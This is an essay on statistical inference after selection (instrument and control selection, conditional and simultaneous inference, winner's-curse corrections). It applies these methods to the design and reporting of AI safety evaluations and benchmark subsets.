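Many studies need control variables as well as instruments, and selecting controls creates another risk. If Lasso drops a control that affects y and is correlated with the instrument, the estimate has omitted-variable bias. Chernozhukov, Hansen and Spindler (2015), in *Post-Selection and Post-Regularization Inference in Linear Models with Many Controls and Instruments*, make the estimate insensitive to small mistakes of this kind:

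1. Use Lasso to predict x from the instruments and controls, which gives x̂.
2. Use Lasso to predict y from the controls alone, and subtract the prediction from y to get ỹ.
3. Use Lasso to predict x̂ from the controls. Subtract this prediction from x to get x̃, and from x̂ to get f̃.
4. Run an IV regression of ỹ on x̃ with f̃ as the instrument.

The last step solves the sample version of E[(ỹ − βx̃)f̃] = 0. This moment condition is "orthogonal", meaning that its derivative with respect to each Lasso coefficient is zero at the true values. Small errors in the coefficients therefore affect the condition only through products of those errors.

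For example, suppose Lasso drops a control whose coefficient in the equation for y is 0.1. If step 3 has removed most of that control's influence from the instrument, leaving a covariance of 0.1 between the two, the moment is off by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If the researcher had skipped step 3 and the covariance were 0.5, the moment would be off by 0.05. With 200 observations, the moment's standard error is about 0.07, so only the larger error would noticeably distort a test.

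Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated data with 200 observations, 300 controls and 150 instruments. A test with a nominal size of 5% rejected the true value 5.4% of the time with their method, compared with 4.3% for an oracle given all the Lasso coefficients. The rate was 9.5% when they kept Lasso but used a moment condition that was not orthogonal. It was 30.2% when they kept the orthogonal condition but replaced Lasso with stepwise regression, which adds and removes variables according to their p-values. Orthogonality therefore does not correct the bias that arises when a lenient search selects irrelevant variables.

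These simulations were favourable to the method because the instruments were strong and a sparse model fitted well. The theorem requires s²(log p)³/n to approach zero as the sample size n grows, where s is the number of nonzero coefficients and p is the number of instruments and controls. In the simulated design this ratio is above 1 even for s = 1, so the condition is not very informative about samples of that size.

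Chernozhukov and colleagues also re-estimated a well-known model of demand for cars, in which price is endogenous and the characteristics of other cars are the instruments. The price coefficient was −0.142 with the original ten instruments, −0.185 when Lasso selected four of them, and −0.221 when Lasso selected from larger sets of controls and instruments. The original estimate implied inelastic demand for 670 products, which makes little sense if firms maximize profits. The last estimate implied it for only 12. One would expect removing useless instruments to shift the coefficient away from the ordinary regression estimate of −0.089, as happened here, but agreement with economic theory doesn't show that the standard errors are right.

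### Conditioning on the selection

Conditional selective inference keeps the selected result but changes the distribution used to judge it. Let T be a normal statistic with unknown mean μ and standard deviation 1, and suppose that a researcher reports T only when it exceeds 3. Among reported results, T follows a truncated normal distribution, the part of the bell curve above 3 rescaled to have a total probability of 1. For any t above 3,

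P(T > t | T > 3) = [1 − Φ(t − μ)] / [1 − Φ(3 − μ)],

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

If the researcher reports T = 3.2, the usual one-sided p-value for μ = 0 is 0.0007. The conditional p-value is 0.00069/0.00135 = 0.51. A value of 3.2 is entirely ordinary among results that had to exceed 3 to appear at all. Inverting the conditional test gives these intervals:

| Reported T | Ordinary 95% interval for μ | Conditional 95% interval for μ |
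|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 1.24 to 5.16 | −15.3 to 4.66 |
| 4 | 2.04 to 5.96 | 0.07 to 5.93 |
| 5 | 3.04 to 6.96 | 2.63 to 6.96 |

The correction is small when T is far above the threshold. When T is just above it, the interval becomes extremely wide, because even if μ were very negative, the rare values of T that passed would be close to 3.

Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, argue that conditional coverage is worth having. They simulated a contest in which one candidate had a true mean of 4 and all the others had a true mean of 0. Bonferroni intervals with a nominal coverage of 90% contained the winner's true mean 98.3% of the time overall, but only 81.1% of the time when the wrong candidate won. Someone who acts on such a result is "wrong twice", about which candidate is best and about how good the winner is. An interval with 90% conditional coverage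 would contain the winner's true mean 90% of the time whichever candidate won.

The argument against conditional corrections is that they can have low power. A correction that only has to be valid on average over all samples can use samples with a clear winner to offset those without one, so its intervals can be much shorter near the threshold. Neufeld and colleagues accept that requiring conditional validity sometimes leaves almost no power.

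### First-stage screens and invalid instruments

The rule that F must exceed 10 is a threshold of this kind. In *Inferring Treatment Effects After Testing Instrument Strength in Linear Models*, Bi, Kang and Taylor (2020) work out how the test of β behaves among samples that pass this rule. They add random noise to the F-test so that it does not use up all the information in the first stage, then simulate the distribution of the test statistic given that the sample passed the noisy F-test. The method works with two-stage least squares and with tests robust to weak instruments. It can also be used with other screens, such as Lasso selection.

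Bi and colleagues reanalysed a 1993 study by David Card, who used living near a college as an instrument for schooling. The effect of schooling on earnings had a p-value of 0.016, and the first-stage F-statistic was about 14. After they corrected for a screen requiring an F-statistic above 10, the p-value was 0.602, so the data no longer rule out zero effect, though they don't show that the effect is zero. The correction is appropriate only if Card would not have reported the result with an F-statistic below 10. He may not have followed that threshold, because it is usually credited to a paper published in 1997.

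Selecting instruments for validity is a different problem, because the researcher also uses the outcome y to choose them. It is common in Mendelian randomization, which uses genetic variants as instruments to estimate, for example, how body weight affects blood pressure. A variant is invalid if it also affects blood pressure other than through body weight. The sisVIVE algorithm allows each variant to have a direct effect on the outcome, estimates these effects with a Lasso penalty, and treats the variants whose estimated direct effect is zero as valid.

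Bi, Kang and Taylor (2019), in *Inference After Selecting Plausibly Valid Instruments with Application to Mendelian Randomization*, condition on which variants the algorithm selected and on the signs of the estimated direct effects. They again add noise to the selection. In their hardest simulations, uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true effect between almost 0% and 70% of the time, while corrected intervals contained it between 80% and 96% of the time. Weak instruments caused part of the remaining shortfall from 95%. A conditional Anderson-Rubin test controlled false rejections at every instrument strength they tried.

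With 315 variants and more than 300,000 people in the UK Biobank, the correction hardly changed the intervals for body weight and blood pressure. Bi and colleagues attribute this to the large sample and strong instruments.

Conditioning on the algorithm's choice does not correct for an earlier search for relevant variants. In *Fighting Noise with Noise*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) simulated such a search with 500 observations and 50,000 candidates, of which seven were valid instruments and two were invalid. They kept the candidates most correlated with x, then took the largest group that agreed on a value of β to be the valid instruments. Most of the instruments declared valid this way were irrelevant. By the earlier algebra, the estimates from irrelevant instruments all tend towards the same false value, about 1.25 in this design, where the true effect is 2, so their agreement looks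 like evidence of validity. Zhang and colleagues remove these instruments using artificial variables that are irrelevant by construction, and use sample splitting when they need valid inference afterwards.

### Data carving

Sample splitting also conditions on the selection, but it discards the first part of the data. *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (2014) illustrates the waste with two independent observations that have the same mean μ, where the researcher continues only if the first exceeds 3. A split then uses the second observation alone and gives an interval of ±1.96 around it. If μ is well above 3, the first observation was almost certain to pass, so it still contains nearly all its information about μ, and the split interval is about 41% longer than necessary. If μ is far below 3, a first observation that passes contains almost no further information, so ignoring it loses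 little.

Data carving selects on one part of the data and tests on all of it, using the truncated distribution for the part that guided the selection. *A parametric distribution for exact post-selection inference with data carving* (Drysdale, 2023) showed that for many selection methods the combined statistic is the sum of a normal and a truncated normal variable. Researchers can therefore compute its distribution directly instead of running the long simulations that earlier versions needed. The held-out data also keep the confidence interval from becoming arbitrarily long.

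In one of Drysdale's simulations of ordinary regression, Lasso selected variables using 85 of 100 observations. Carving had 37 percentage points more power than splitting, and 16 points more than conditional inference that used all 100 observations for the selection. This comparison puts splitting at a disadvantage, because it had only 15 observations left for its test. Drysdale's exact results require normal errors with known variance and a selection rule that can be written as a set of linear inequalities in the outcomes. Carved results still depend on the random split.

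Statisticians call a procedure inadmissible if another is never worse and sometimes better. *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* proves that splitting is inadmissible in a broad class of models. *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (2022) proves that, for control of the familywise error rate, carving is generally inadmissible too. But a better procedure may be hard to compute or need information that the researcher lacks. Carving needs a selection event that is known and mathematically tractable, as Rasines and Young note, while splitting needs only a second part of the data that the selection did not use.

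### Covering every possible selection

Simultaneous inference makes all the intervals correct at once, so the analyst doesn't have to describe the selection. Richard Berk and colleagues proposed this for ordinary regression in 2013. An analyst with p regressors can choose any subset of them, and the coefficient of a given regressor means something different in each subset. Berk and colleagues widen the intervals until, with 95% probability, every coefficient in every subset lies inside its own interval. The reported interval is then correct too, however the analyst chose the subset.

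Kuchibhotla and colleagues prove that protection against every selection rule is equivalent to simultaneous coverage, so no weaker guarantee is enough. An analyst who may use any rule could look for a subset whose interval misses its target and report that one. The reported interval would then be correct only when all the intervals are correct.

The computation in the 2013 method grows exponentially with the number of regressors, p. Twenty regressors produce more than a million subsets and about ten million coefficients. The method also assumes normal errors with constant variance. Kuchibhotla and colleagues constructed confidence regions that require computation only in proportion to p and remain valid when the linear model is wrong. However, these regions do not directly give an interval of the form "estimate plus or minus a margin" for each coefficient.

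Both methods are for ordinary regression, but the Sup test follows the same logic for a choice among single instruments. Its critical value does not cover an instrument that the researcher builds by weighting many candidates. With 200 independent candidates, the largest statistic over all possible weightings is the square root of the sum of the 200 squared statistics. Its 10% critical value is 15.0, compared with 3.47 for choosing one candidate. Protecting against every possible choice at once therefore raises the critical value a little for a short list but a great deal for a flexible search.

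### Correcting the winner

Researchers often report the largest of several estimates. When the estimates are noisy, the largest tends to overstate the true value it estimates, which is known as the winner's curse. Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey correct for this in *Inference on Winners* (2024) by conditioning on which candidate had the largest estimate. When the estimates are independent, that estimate then has a normal distribution truncated at the second-largest.

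The earlier table therefore applies here as well. If the winner scores 3.2 and the runner-up 3.0, the conditional interval runs from −15.3 to 4.66. To avoid such long intervals, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey propose a hybrid. For a final interval with 95% coverage, they first compute a simultaneous interval with 99.5% coverage, then apply the conditional method only to values inside it. With two candidates, the hybrid interval in this example runs from 0.18 to 4.72. In return, the hybrid gives up exact conditional coverage and guarantees 95% coverage only on average over all possible winners.

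### Different corrections for different purposes

In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) compare corrections for randomized experiments in which a firm adopts the best-performing of several treatments. They distinguish three quantities. Suppose treatment A has a true value of 10 and treatment B a true value of 9, but B wins with an estimate of 12. The estimate is 3 above B's true value, which they call the selective winner's curse, and 2 above the true value of A, the best treatment, which they call the global winner's curse. The firm's regret is the 1 it loses by adopting B instead of A. The selective curse minus the global curse equals the regret in every sample.

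A correction can reduce bias and still make the estimate less accurate. If two treatments have equal true values and each estimate has a standard error of 1, the larger estimate is too high by 0.56 on average and has a mean squared error of 1. Cross-fitting picks the winner on each half of the data and estimates its value on the other half. This removes the bias but raises the mean squared error to 1.32. Averaging the two estimates would give a mean squared error of 0.5 here, but would be a poor choice if one treatment were much better.

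The usual standard error for cross-fitting assumes that the two halves' results are independent. In this example they are positively correlated, and a nominal 95% interval covers the true value only about 92% of the time.

Berman and colleagues ran 20,000 simulated experiments for each combination of sample size, noise and difference between two treatments. Their main recommendations are:

| Difference between treatments | To reduce bias | To reduce squared error | For 95% coverage |
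|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap correction or Bayesian shrinkage | Sample splitting |
| Small to moderate | Cross-fitting or bootstrap correction | Bayesian shrinkage or no correction | Empirical likelihood or the hybrid |
| Large | No correction | No correction | No correction |

The bootstrap correction resamples the data, measures how much the winner's value is overstated in the resamples, and subtracts that amount. Bayesian shrinkage pulls every estimate towards the overall average. Berman and colleagues propose empirical likelihood intervals, whose critical value depends on whether the treatments appear to be tied. They prove that the intervals have correct coverage in large samples for any fixed difference between treatments, but not uniformly, so coverage could be wrong at a given sample size when the treatments are nearly tied.

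Picking the winner on the full sample gives the lowest regret in all these cases, because splitting makes the choice less reliable. If the true difference between the treatments equals the standard error of its full-sample estimate, the firm picks the worse one 16% of the time with the full sample and 24% with half of it.

Simulations based on a commercial testing platform, with two to ten treatments and 5,700 visitors, gave similar results. Cross-fitting did best on bias when there were few treatments. Shrinkage did best on squared error at first, and the bootstrap did best as the number of treatments grew. Empirical likelihood and the hybrid did best on coverage. A researcher would have to decide which of these criteria matters before choosing a correction.

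### When nobody recorded the selection rule

Conditional methods can give badly wrong results if the researcher misstates the selection rule. In the example with T = 3.2, if the real threshold was 3 but the researcher remembers it as 2, the conditional p-value for μ = 0 comes out as 0.03 instead of 0.51. Data carving has the same weakness for the part of the data that guided the selection. The corrections for winners require knowing that the winner was selected for having the largest estimate. They also require the losing candidates' estimates, which studies often leave out.

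The Lasso methods do not require a description of the selection event, but they do require that the researcher used a selection method with a proven error rate and kept its first result. Stepwise regression failed the error-rate requirement in simulations by Chernozhukov and colleagues.

Informal choices are hard to fit into these frameworks. Bi and colleagues chose to study sisVIVE partly because selection based on a researcher's knowledge of the subject varies from person to person and is hard to write down as a rule. Kuchibhotla and colleagues argue that statisticians should assume unreported informal selection, because analysts rarely stop at one formal method when they dislike its result. Simultaneous intervals allow for this if the list of candidates includes everything the analyst might have reported. Sample splitting doesn't need that list, but it requires a record showing that the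 analyst made the choice before looking at the test data.

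## What carries over from instruments to safety evaluations

Econometricians and statisticians developed these corrections for regressions and experiments, and nobody appears to have applied the Sup Score test to an AI evaluation. The comparison below is therefore an original argument, not an established result. Psychologists encountered the evaluators' half of the problem long ago. *A longstanding principle in statistics* (Gelman, 2009) relays a correspondent's description of Edward Cureton's 1950 paper, "Validity, Reliability, and Baloney", which examined how much a test's validation is worth when psychologists compute it on the same data they used to choose the test's questions.

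### Noise in the choice and noise in the report

In the example with 200 irrelevant instruments, the damage depended on ρ, the correlation between the statistic that guided the choice and the one in the test. An evaluator also chooses by one noisy number and reports another, and the damage again depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. Call this correlation r. If an evaluator picks the best of m candidates that have equal true values and independent, normal errors, the reported score is too high on average by

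r × σ × (the expected largest of m standard normals),

where σ is the standard error of the reported score.

Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests in each of 40 categories, and an evaluator tries 100 requests per category. Each measured refusal rate has a standard error of four points. If the evaluator reports the category with the highest rate, r is 1 and the reported rate averages about 88%. If the evaluator chooses the category using the first 50 requests and reports the rate on all 100, r is 0.71 and the overstatement falls from about eight points to about six. If the evaluator chooses the category using one set of requests and reports the rate on a fresh set, r is zero and the bias disappears.

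Running the same requests a second time only partly helps. A model's answers can vary from run to run, and a second run replaces the error from that variation with a new draw. But the sampled requests may also be easier to refuse than others in their category, and a second run doesn't correct for that. If the model always treats a given request the same way, the second run repeats the first and r is still 1.

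Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove a bound that covers any way of choosing. Let φ be the list of estimates that an analyst could report, T the one that the analyst picks, and μ_T its true value. If each estimate has roughly normal or lighter-tailed noise with standard deviation σ, then

|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ σ√(2I(T; φ)).

I(T; φ) is the mutual information between the choice and the estimates, which measures how much the choice depends on their noise. It is zero when the analyst chooses in advance or from independent data. It equals log m when the analyst reports the largest of m independent estimates with equal means. With 40 candidates, the bound on the bias is then 2.7σ, and the actual bias is 2.2σ. If the analyst instead reports one of the top ten at random, the bound falls to 1.7σ. The bound also covers informal exploration, such as plotting averages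 and discarding some variables before choosing a result, but the size of I(T; φ) is then hard to know.

The bias arises differently in a safety evaluation than in an IV regression. In IV regression, it comes through endogeneity, even if the economist never looks at wages when choosing an instrument. A refusal rate is an average, usually with no endogenous regressor or structural error, so r comes from reusing data instead.

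This makes the evaluator's problem potentially worse but also easier to fix. The largest ρ that Angrist and Kolesár estimated was 0.47, while r is 1 whenever an evaluator reports the same score used for selection. At r = 1, picking the most extreme of 200 independent candidates would make a 10% test reject a true null hypothesis in practically every sample. But an evaluator can often bring r down to zero by writing new prompts, whereas an economist cannot generate more quarters of inflation data.

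The direction of the error also differs. Choosing instruments by fit pulls the result towards the ordinary regression estimate, while choosing scores by size biases the result towards whatever the evaluator was looking for. A developer may be looking for high refusal rates, and a team trying to expose failures may be looking for low ones.

### Items as candidates, models as observations

The closest parallel to Dovì's 359 instruments and 179 observations is a search through thousands of benchmark items for those that predict some outcome across models. Each item is a candidate predictor and each model is an observation, and there are rarely more than a few dozen models.

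In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) tested 18 speech models on about 16,000 items from 40 tasks. They also collected 776 ratings from people who had ten-minute conversations with seven of the models. Scores on the full benchmark correlated at 0.85 with the ratings, and scores on small selected subsets did no better. A regression that weighted the selected items to predict the ratings reached a correlation of 0.98.

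Seven models are very few for this purpose. Even for a benchmark fixed in advance, a correlation of 0.85 across seven models has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.27 to 0.98. Searching through many items can also produce a high correlation by chance. If 16,000 items had independent, normally distributed scores with no relation to the ratings, the highest correlation with the ratings of seven models would typically be about 0.98. It would be about 0.80 with 18 models and about 0.44 with 77.

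Gan and colleagues chose items to reproduce the full-benchmark scores instead of running that search, and they used the ratings only to fit the weights. But without a penalty, a regression on dozens of item scores can exactly match any ratings of seven models. The correlation between its predictions and the ratings is therefore informative only for models left out of the fit.

Gan and colleagues did use left-out models to compare selection methods. They repeatedly chose items using 12 models and checked how well scores on those items tracked full-benchmark scores for the other six. With 50 items drawn at random, balanced across tasks, the average correlation was 0.86. Trying 1,000 random subsets and keeping the one that predicted best gave 0.80, and taking the items on which models differed most gave 0.72. The best method, which grouped items by wording, sound and past scores and took one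 from each group, reached 0.93. Gan and colleagues suggest that the methods that learned to predict scores did poorly because they overfitted the few models available. These results resemble the contrast in Dovì's simulations between random selection and crude thresholding, although here the harm is worse prediction, not false rejection.

A small set of models can mislead even without a search. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which studies 133 benchmarks, describes this problem in pairs of benchmarks that share only five models, all of them frontier models. The strongest model overall tends to come first on both, so nearly any two benchmarks appear to predict each other. Because the correlation among those five models is real, a stricter critical value would not help, but a more varied set of models would. Models from one developer also share data and training methods, so an evaluator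 who splits the models should hold out whole families, for the same reason that Meng holds out whole clusters.

### Search error and a changed estimand

Choosing items can cause two separate faults. Let S be the score on the chosen items, μ_T the score that the model would get with unlimited data of the same kind, and μ* the risk that the evaluator set out to measure. Then

S − μ* = (S − μ_T) + (μ_T − μ*).

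The first difference is search error. Fresh data remove the bias it causes, and the other corrections for selection account for or reduce that bias. The second difference is a change in the estimand, which collecting more data does not affect.

If a model has a failure rate of 1% in half of its categories and 9% in the other half, its average failure rate is 5%. An evaluator who has unlimited data but reports only the safest category will report 1%. That figure has no search error and is correct for the category, but it is four percentage points below the model's average.

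Valid instruments all have the same estimand unless effects differ between people, as in the case Yu studies. Benchmark items nearly always differ in difficulty, so almost any selection that depends on difficulty changes the estimand.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, chose items from six safety benchmarks for how well the items separated safer models from less safe ones. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, gives each item a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply the item separates strong from weak test-takers. For their fixed subsets, Spagliardi and colleagues first discarded items whose variance across models was 0.01 or less. With between 29 and 82 models per benchmark, an item's variance exceeds this limit if even one model's result differs from the rest, so the rule removes only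 items that every model handled safely or every model handled unsafely.

This makes sense for ranking models, which was their aim. They judged each subset by how well it reproduced the order of ten held-out models on the full benchmark. An item that every model fails cannot affect that order, but it does affect the level of risk. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, and earlier models all passed 60, all failed ten, and had mixed results on the other 30. A new model that fails only those ten would score 100% on the informative subset and 90% on the full benchmark, because the subset omits the attacks that work on every model.

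The shift can go in either direction. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports tests on versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, in several languages. Subsets of the most informative items overstated accuracy on the full benchmark by about eight points when the item response model included discrimination. When the model used only difficulty, the subsets understated accuracy by 6.5 points because the most informative items were harder than average. They also understated accuracy for language models not used to select the items. Testing on held-out models, which protects against search error, therefore did not undo the change in estimand.

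An evaluator can sometimes undo the change by weighting the items. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, describes a method called FAQ-PAI that keeps some uniform random sampling of items, records the sampling probabilities, and uses them to correct the final score. In the simplest version, an item with a 10% chance of selection counts ten times. The estimate becomes unstable when a few items have very large weights, and weighting cannot correct for items that had no chance of selection. The survey advises researchers to record every selection, check coverage and state how they calculate the final score.

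Even perfect weighting recovers only the average over the original pool of items. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) corrects the winner's curse in leaderboards, but says that the relevance of the corrected scores to deployment depends on how representative the benchmark is and what its score means. It adds that contamination (test items in a model's training data) and selective reporting can cause biases beyond the one it corrects. Evaluators also cannot use a critical value to determine whether a set of prompts represents the harm that worries them.

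### Three claims about 40 categories

The right correction for search error depends on the claim. Suppose that an evaluator tests a model on 40 categories of harmful request, with 100 independent trials in each, and sets a limit of 5% on the failure rate. A category "passes" if its true rate is below the limit. The evaluator may want to make any of these claims, each with at most a 5% chance of making it falsely:

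| Claim | What the evaluator must rule out | Level of each test |
|---|---|---|
| Some category fails | Every category is within the limit | 5%/40 |
| Every category passes | At least one category is at or over the limit | 5% |
| This category, picked afterwards, passes | The picked category is at or over the limit | 5%/40 |

If the claim is that some category fails, the evaluator has 40 chances of a false alarm, so a Sup test is suitable. For a category named in advance, ten failures in 100 would be enough to show a rate above 5%. But if all 40 categories have a true failure rate of exactly 5%, then in 68% of evaluations at least one of them will reach ten failures. A Bonferroni correction raises the threshold to 14 failures in a single category.

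Statisticians call this a union-intersection test. *Familial inference* (2022) contrasts it with the intersection-union test, which reverses the roles of the two hypotheses.

To claim that every category passes, the evaluator tests each of the 40 categories at the full 5% level and makes the claim only if all of them pass. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980; results published in a journal in 1982) showed that this requires no correction for multiple testing. One of its examples is upholstery fabric, which has to meet separate standards for strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. A buyer wants to limit the "consumer's risk", the probability of accepting fabric that falls short of at least one standard.

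If the claim is false, at least one category is at or over the limit. The evaluator can make the claim only if that category passes its own test, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other 39 to pass as well cannot make a false claim more likely. This holds even if the tests are not independent, such as when the same weakness causes failures in several categories.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) applies both rules to online experiments. A firm must adjust the significance level of each test if it wants to show improvement on at least one measure, but not if it wants to show that none of its measures has become unacceptably worse.

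With 100 trials and a 5% limit, a category passes its test if it has no failures or one. If all 40 categories have no failures, the evaluator can say more than that they are below 5%. For a category with no failures in n trials, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 100 this is 3.0%. By Berger's argument, the evaluator can then claim with 95% confidence that all 40 rates are at most 3.0%, including the rate for any category that a reader singles out later.

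The drawback is what Berger calls the producer's risk, the probability of rejecting a good product. Suppose every category has a true failure rate of 1%, well within the limit. Each category passes its test 74% of the time, but all 40 pass only about once in 200,000 evaluations. With 500 trials per category, all 40 would pass more than 99% of the time. Berger also uses a theorem by Erich Lehmann to show that, under some further conditions, this test is at least as powerful as any other test of the claim in which better results never turn a pass into a fail. The evaluator therefore needs more trials, rather than a different test, to lower the producer's risk.

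**"This category, picked afterwards, passes."** Suppose several of the 40 categories fail their tests, and the evaluator reports only one that had no failures in 100 trials, with the upper bound of 3.0%. This bound is no longer valid, because the evaluator chose the category after seeing its result. If all 40 categories have a true failure rate of 5%, at least one of them shows no failures in about 21% of evaluations. At least one has no more than one failure, and so appears to pass, in 78%.

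A valid bound has to hold for all 40 categories at once. Replacing 0.05 with 0.05/40 in the formula gives a bound of 6.5%, which is above the limit. So 100 clean trials in one category support a pass if every other category is also clean, but not if the evaluator picked that category from a mixed set of results.

In *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) study this problem for events that have not yet occurred in a sample, such as a mutation absent from every patient so far. They start from the approximation log(M/α)/n for M categories, which gives 6.7% here. They warn against correcting only for the categories with no events. If only one of the 40 has no events, that method makes no correction at all. They also derive bounds that use the data to replace M with a smaller effective number,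 but these help mainly in large samples.

Testing the picked category again on fresh trials requires fewer additional trials. To bring the simultaneous bound below 5%, the evaluator needs 131 trials without a failure in the picked category, which means planning 131 trials for each of the 40 categories, 1,240 more in total than before. If the evaluator instead picks a category from the first 100 trials of each and then tests it again, 59 new trials without a failure are enough.

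Another way to avoid the correction is to fix the order of the tests in advance. Hsu and Berger (1998), in *Stepwise Confidence Intervals without Multiplicity Adjustment for Dose Response and Toxicity Studies*, explain that such tests need no adjustment if the researcher stops at the first one that fails. An evaluator could list the categories by importance, test each at 5%, and claim a pass for every category before the first failure. A claim can be false only if the first category on the list that is truly at or over the limit passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. But if the third category fails, the evaluator can't claim a pass for any of the 37 after it, however good their results.

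Sup methods can also certify subgroups that an auditor picks after seeing the data. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) measures how far a model's performance in many subgroups of people deviates from a standard, and bootstraps the largest deviation, weighted by subgroup size. In large samples, all the auditor's certificates are correct at once with the chosen probability. The bootstrap accounts for overlap between subgroups, so it improves on Bonferroni. Exact binomial bounds are safer for very rare failures, because resampling a category with no observed failures always gives no failures.

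All these bounds assume that the evaluator fixed the number of trials beforehand and that the trials are independent. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which uses the same formula to audit false alarms by a detector of AI-written text, notes that trials can be dependent when their prompts have a common origin. The 95% describes how often the procedure gives a correct bound over repeated audits, not the probability that the true rate is below a particular bound, such as 3.0%.

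### When a Sup test finds nothing

If a Sup test for "some category fails" finds nothing significant, that does not show that the model is safe. The test controls the probability of a false alarm, but not the probability of missing a dangerous category.

Suppose that one of the 40 categories has a true failure rate of 10%, twice the limit. It reaches the 14 failures required for detection in only about 12% of evaluations. If the evaluator adds 360 harmless categories, the requirement rises to 16 failures and the chance of detecting the dangerous category falls to 4%, even though the model is no safer.

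Running fewer trials has a similar effect. A claim that a category fails needs a lower bound above the limit, while a claim that it passes needs an upper bound below the limit. With no failures, the lower bound is zero whatever the number of trials. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports this result for language models whose sampled outputs included nothing harmful. The upper bounds do depend on the number of trials:

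| Trials per category | Lower bound, no failures | Upper bound if all 40 categories are clean | Upper bound for a clean category picked afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 25.9% | 48.7% |
| 59 | 0 | 4.95% | 10.7% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% | 6.5% |
| 131 | 0 | 2.3% | 4.97% |

The Sup test fails to reject in every row. After ten trials per category, the data are still compatible with a failure rate of one in four.

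IV researchers are less likely to make this mistake when they report a confidence set, because a very wide set shows how little can be learned from the data. An evaluator who reports only that no category significantly exceeded the limit gives no such warning, but could do so by also reporting the upper bound and number of trials for each category.

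## Selected benchmark items and top scores

Suppose a safety report covers 20 hazard categories, and the model's true unsafe rate is 10% in each. With 100 test items per category, each measured rate has a standard error of three percentage points. If the report shows only the lowest measured rate, that rate averages about 4.4% by the normal formula in the previous section. The exact binomial average is 4.8%, which is higher because the distribution of such small counts has a short lower tail. Either way, the model looks about twice as safe as it is, even though the evaluator scored every answer correctly.

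The usual 95% interval often misses the true rate for the lowest category. With five unsafe answers in 100, it runs from 0.7% to 9.3%, which excludes the true rate, and the lowest category has five or fewer unsafe answers in about 69% of evaluations. An exact binomial interval does better but still misses the true rate in 38% of evaluations.

If the evaluator instead uses 50 items from each category to pick one and reports the rate on that category's other 50, the reported rate averages 10% again, but its standard error rises from 3 points to 4.2. Writing 100 new items for the chosen category would keep the standard error at 3 points and add only 5% to the 2,000 items already run. An evaluator who only wants the overall unsafe rate doesn't need to choose a category. The average over all 20 has no selection bias and a standard error of 0.7 points.

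### Holding out items, runs or models

An evaluator can split the data in several ways, and each split supports a different claim.

| Held out | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The same model would score about this on new items of the same kind | Items from other sources, and other models |
| Repeated runs | The same model would score about this on exactly these items | Luck in which items the evaluator sampled |
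| Models | The chosen items rank or score similar new models about this well | Models unlike the old ones |

Repeated runs give the weakest protection. Suppose an item with an unsafe answer in the first run gets another in the second run 55% of the time, and any other item gets one 5% of the time. The overall unsafe rate is 10% in both runs. The category that looked safest in the first run, at 4.8%, averages 7.4% in the second, so about half of the bias remains.

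A split by items can also fail if the items are related. If an evaluator builds 100 items by inserting ten requests into each of ten jailbreak templates, a random split puts every template in both halves. A category that looked safe because the model happened to resist those templates will look safe again in the held-out half. The evaluator should hold out whole templates, for the same reason economists hold out whole schools.

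Researchers who shorten a benchmark usually hold out models, because they want a set of items they can reuse. To claim that a method of choosing items works for new models and new items, they would have to hold out both.

### Choosing safety items with item response theory

The six-benchmark study by Spagliardi and colleagues splits by models. Its item response model gives each language model a safety ability θ and each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The probability of a safe response is

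P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

The item's Fisher information, which measures how much one response reveals about θ, is a²P(1 − P). For a = 2, this is 1 if the model has an even chance of responding safely, but only 0.19 if it responds safely 95% of the time. The most informative items therefore have high discrimination and a difficulty close to the model's ability.

The adaptive method starts from a guess of θ, gives the model the item with the most information at that value, updates the guess after each response, and repeats. Different models get different items. The study also tests several rules for choosing one fixed subset for every model:

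- "Total Fisher" takes the items with the most information, summed over the training models.
- "Marginal Fisher" adds one item at a time, choosing whichever most reduces the standard errors of the training models' abilities given the items already in the subset. A variant takes items from four bands of difficulty in turn.
- An adapted "Anchor Point" method groups items on which models respond alike and keeps one item from each group.
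- An adapted "DISCO" method takes the items on which the training models disagree most.

For each benchmark, Spagliardi and colleagues set aside ten models at random, used the rest to estimate the item parameters and choose the items, and then ranked the ten. They calculated Spearman's rank correlation between this ranking and the one from the full benchmark, averaged over 70 to 100 random splits. The table shows the smallest subset with which the adaptive method reached a correlation of 0.90, and the correlation for randomly chosen items at the same size.

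| Benchmark | Items | Adaptive subset | Agreement, adaptive | Agreement, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

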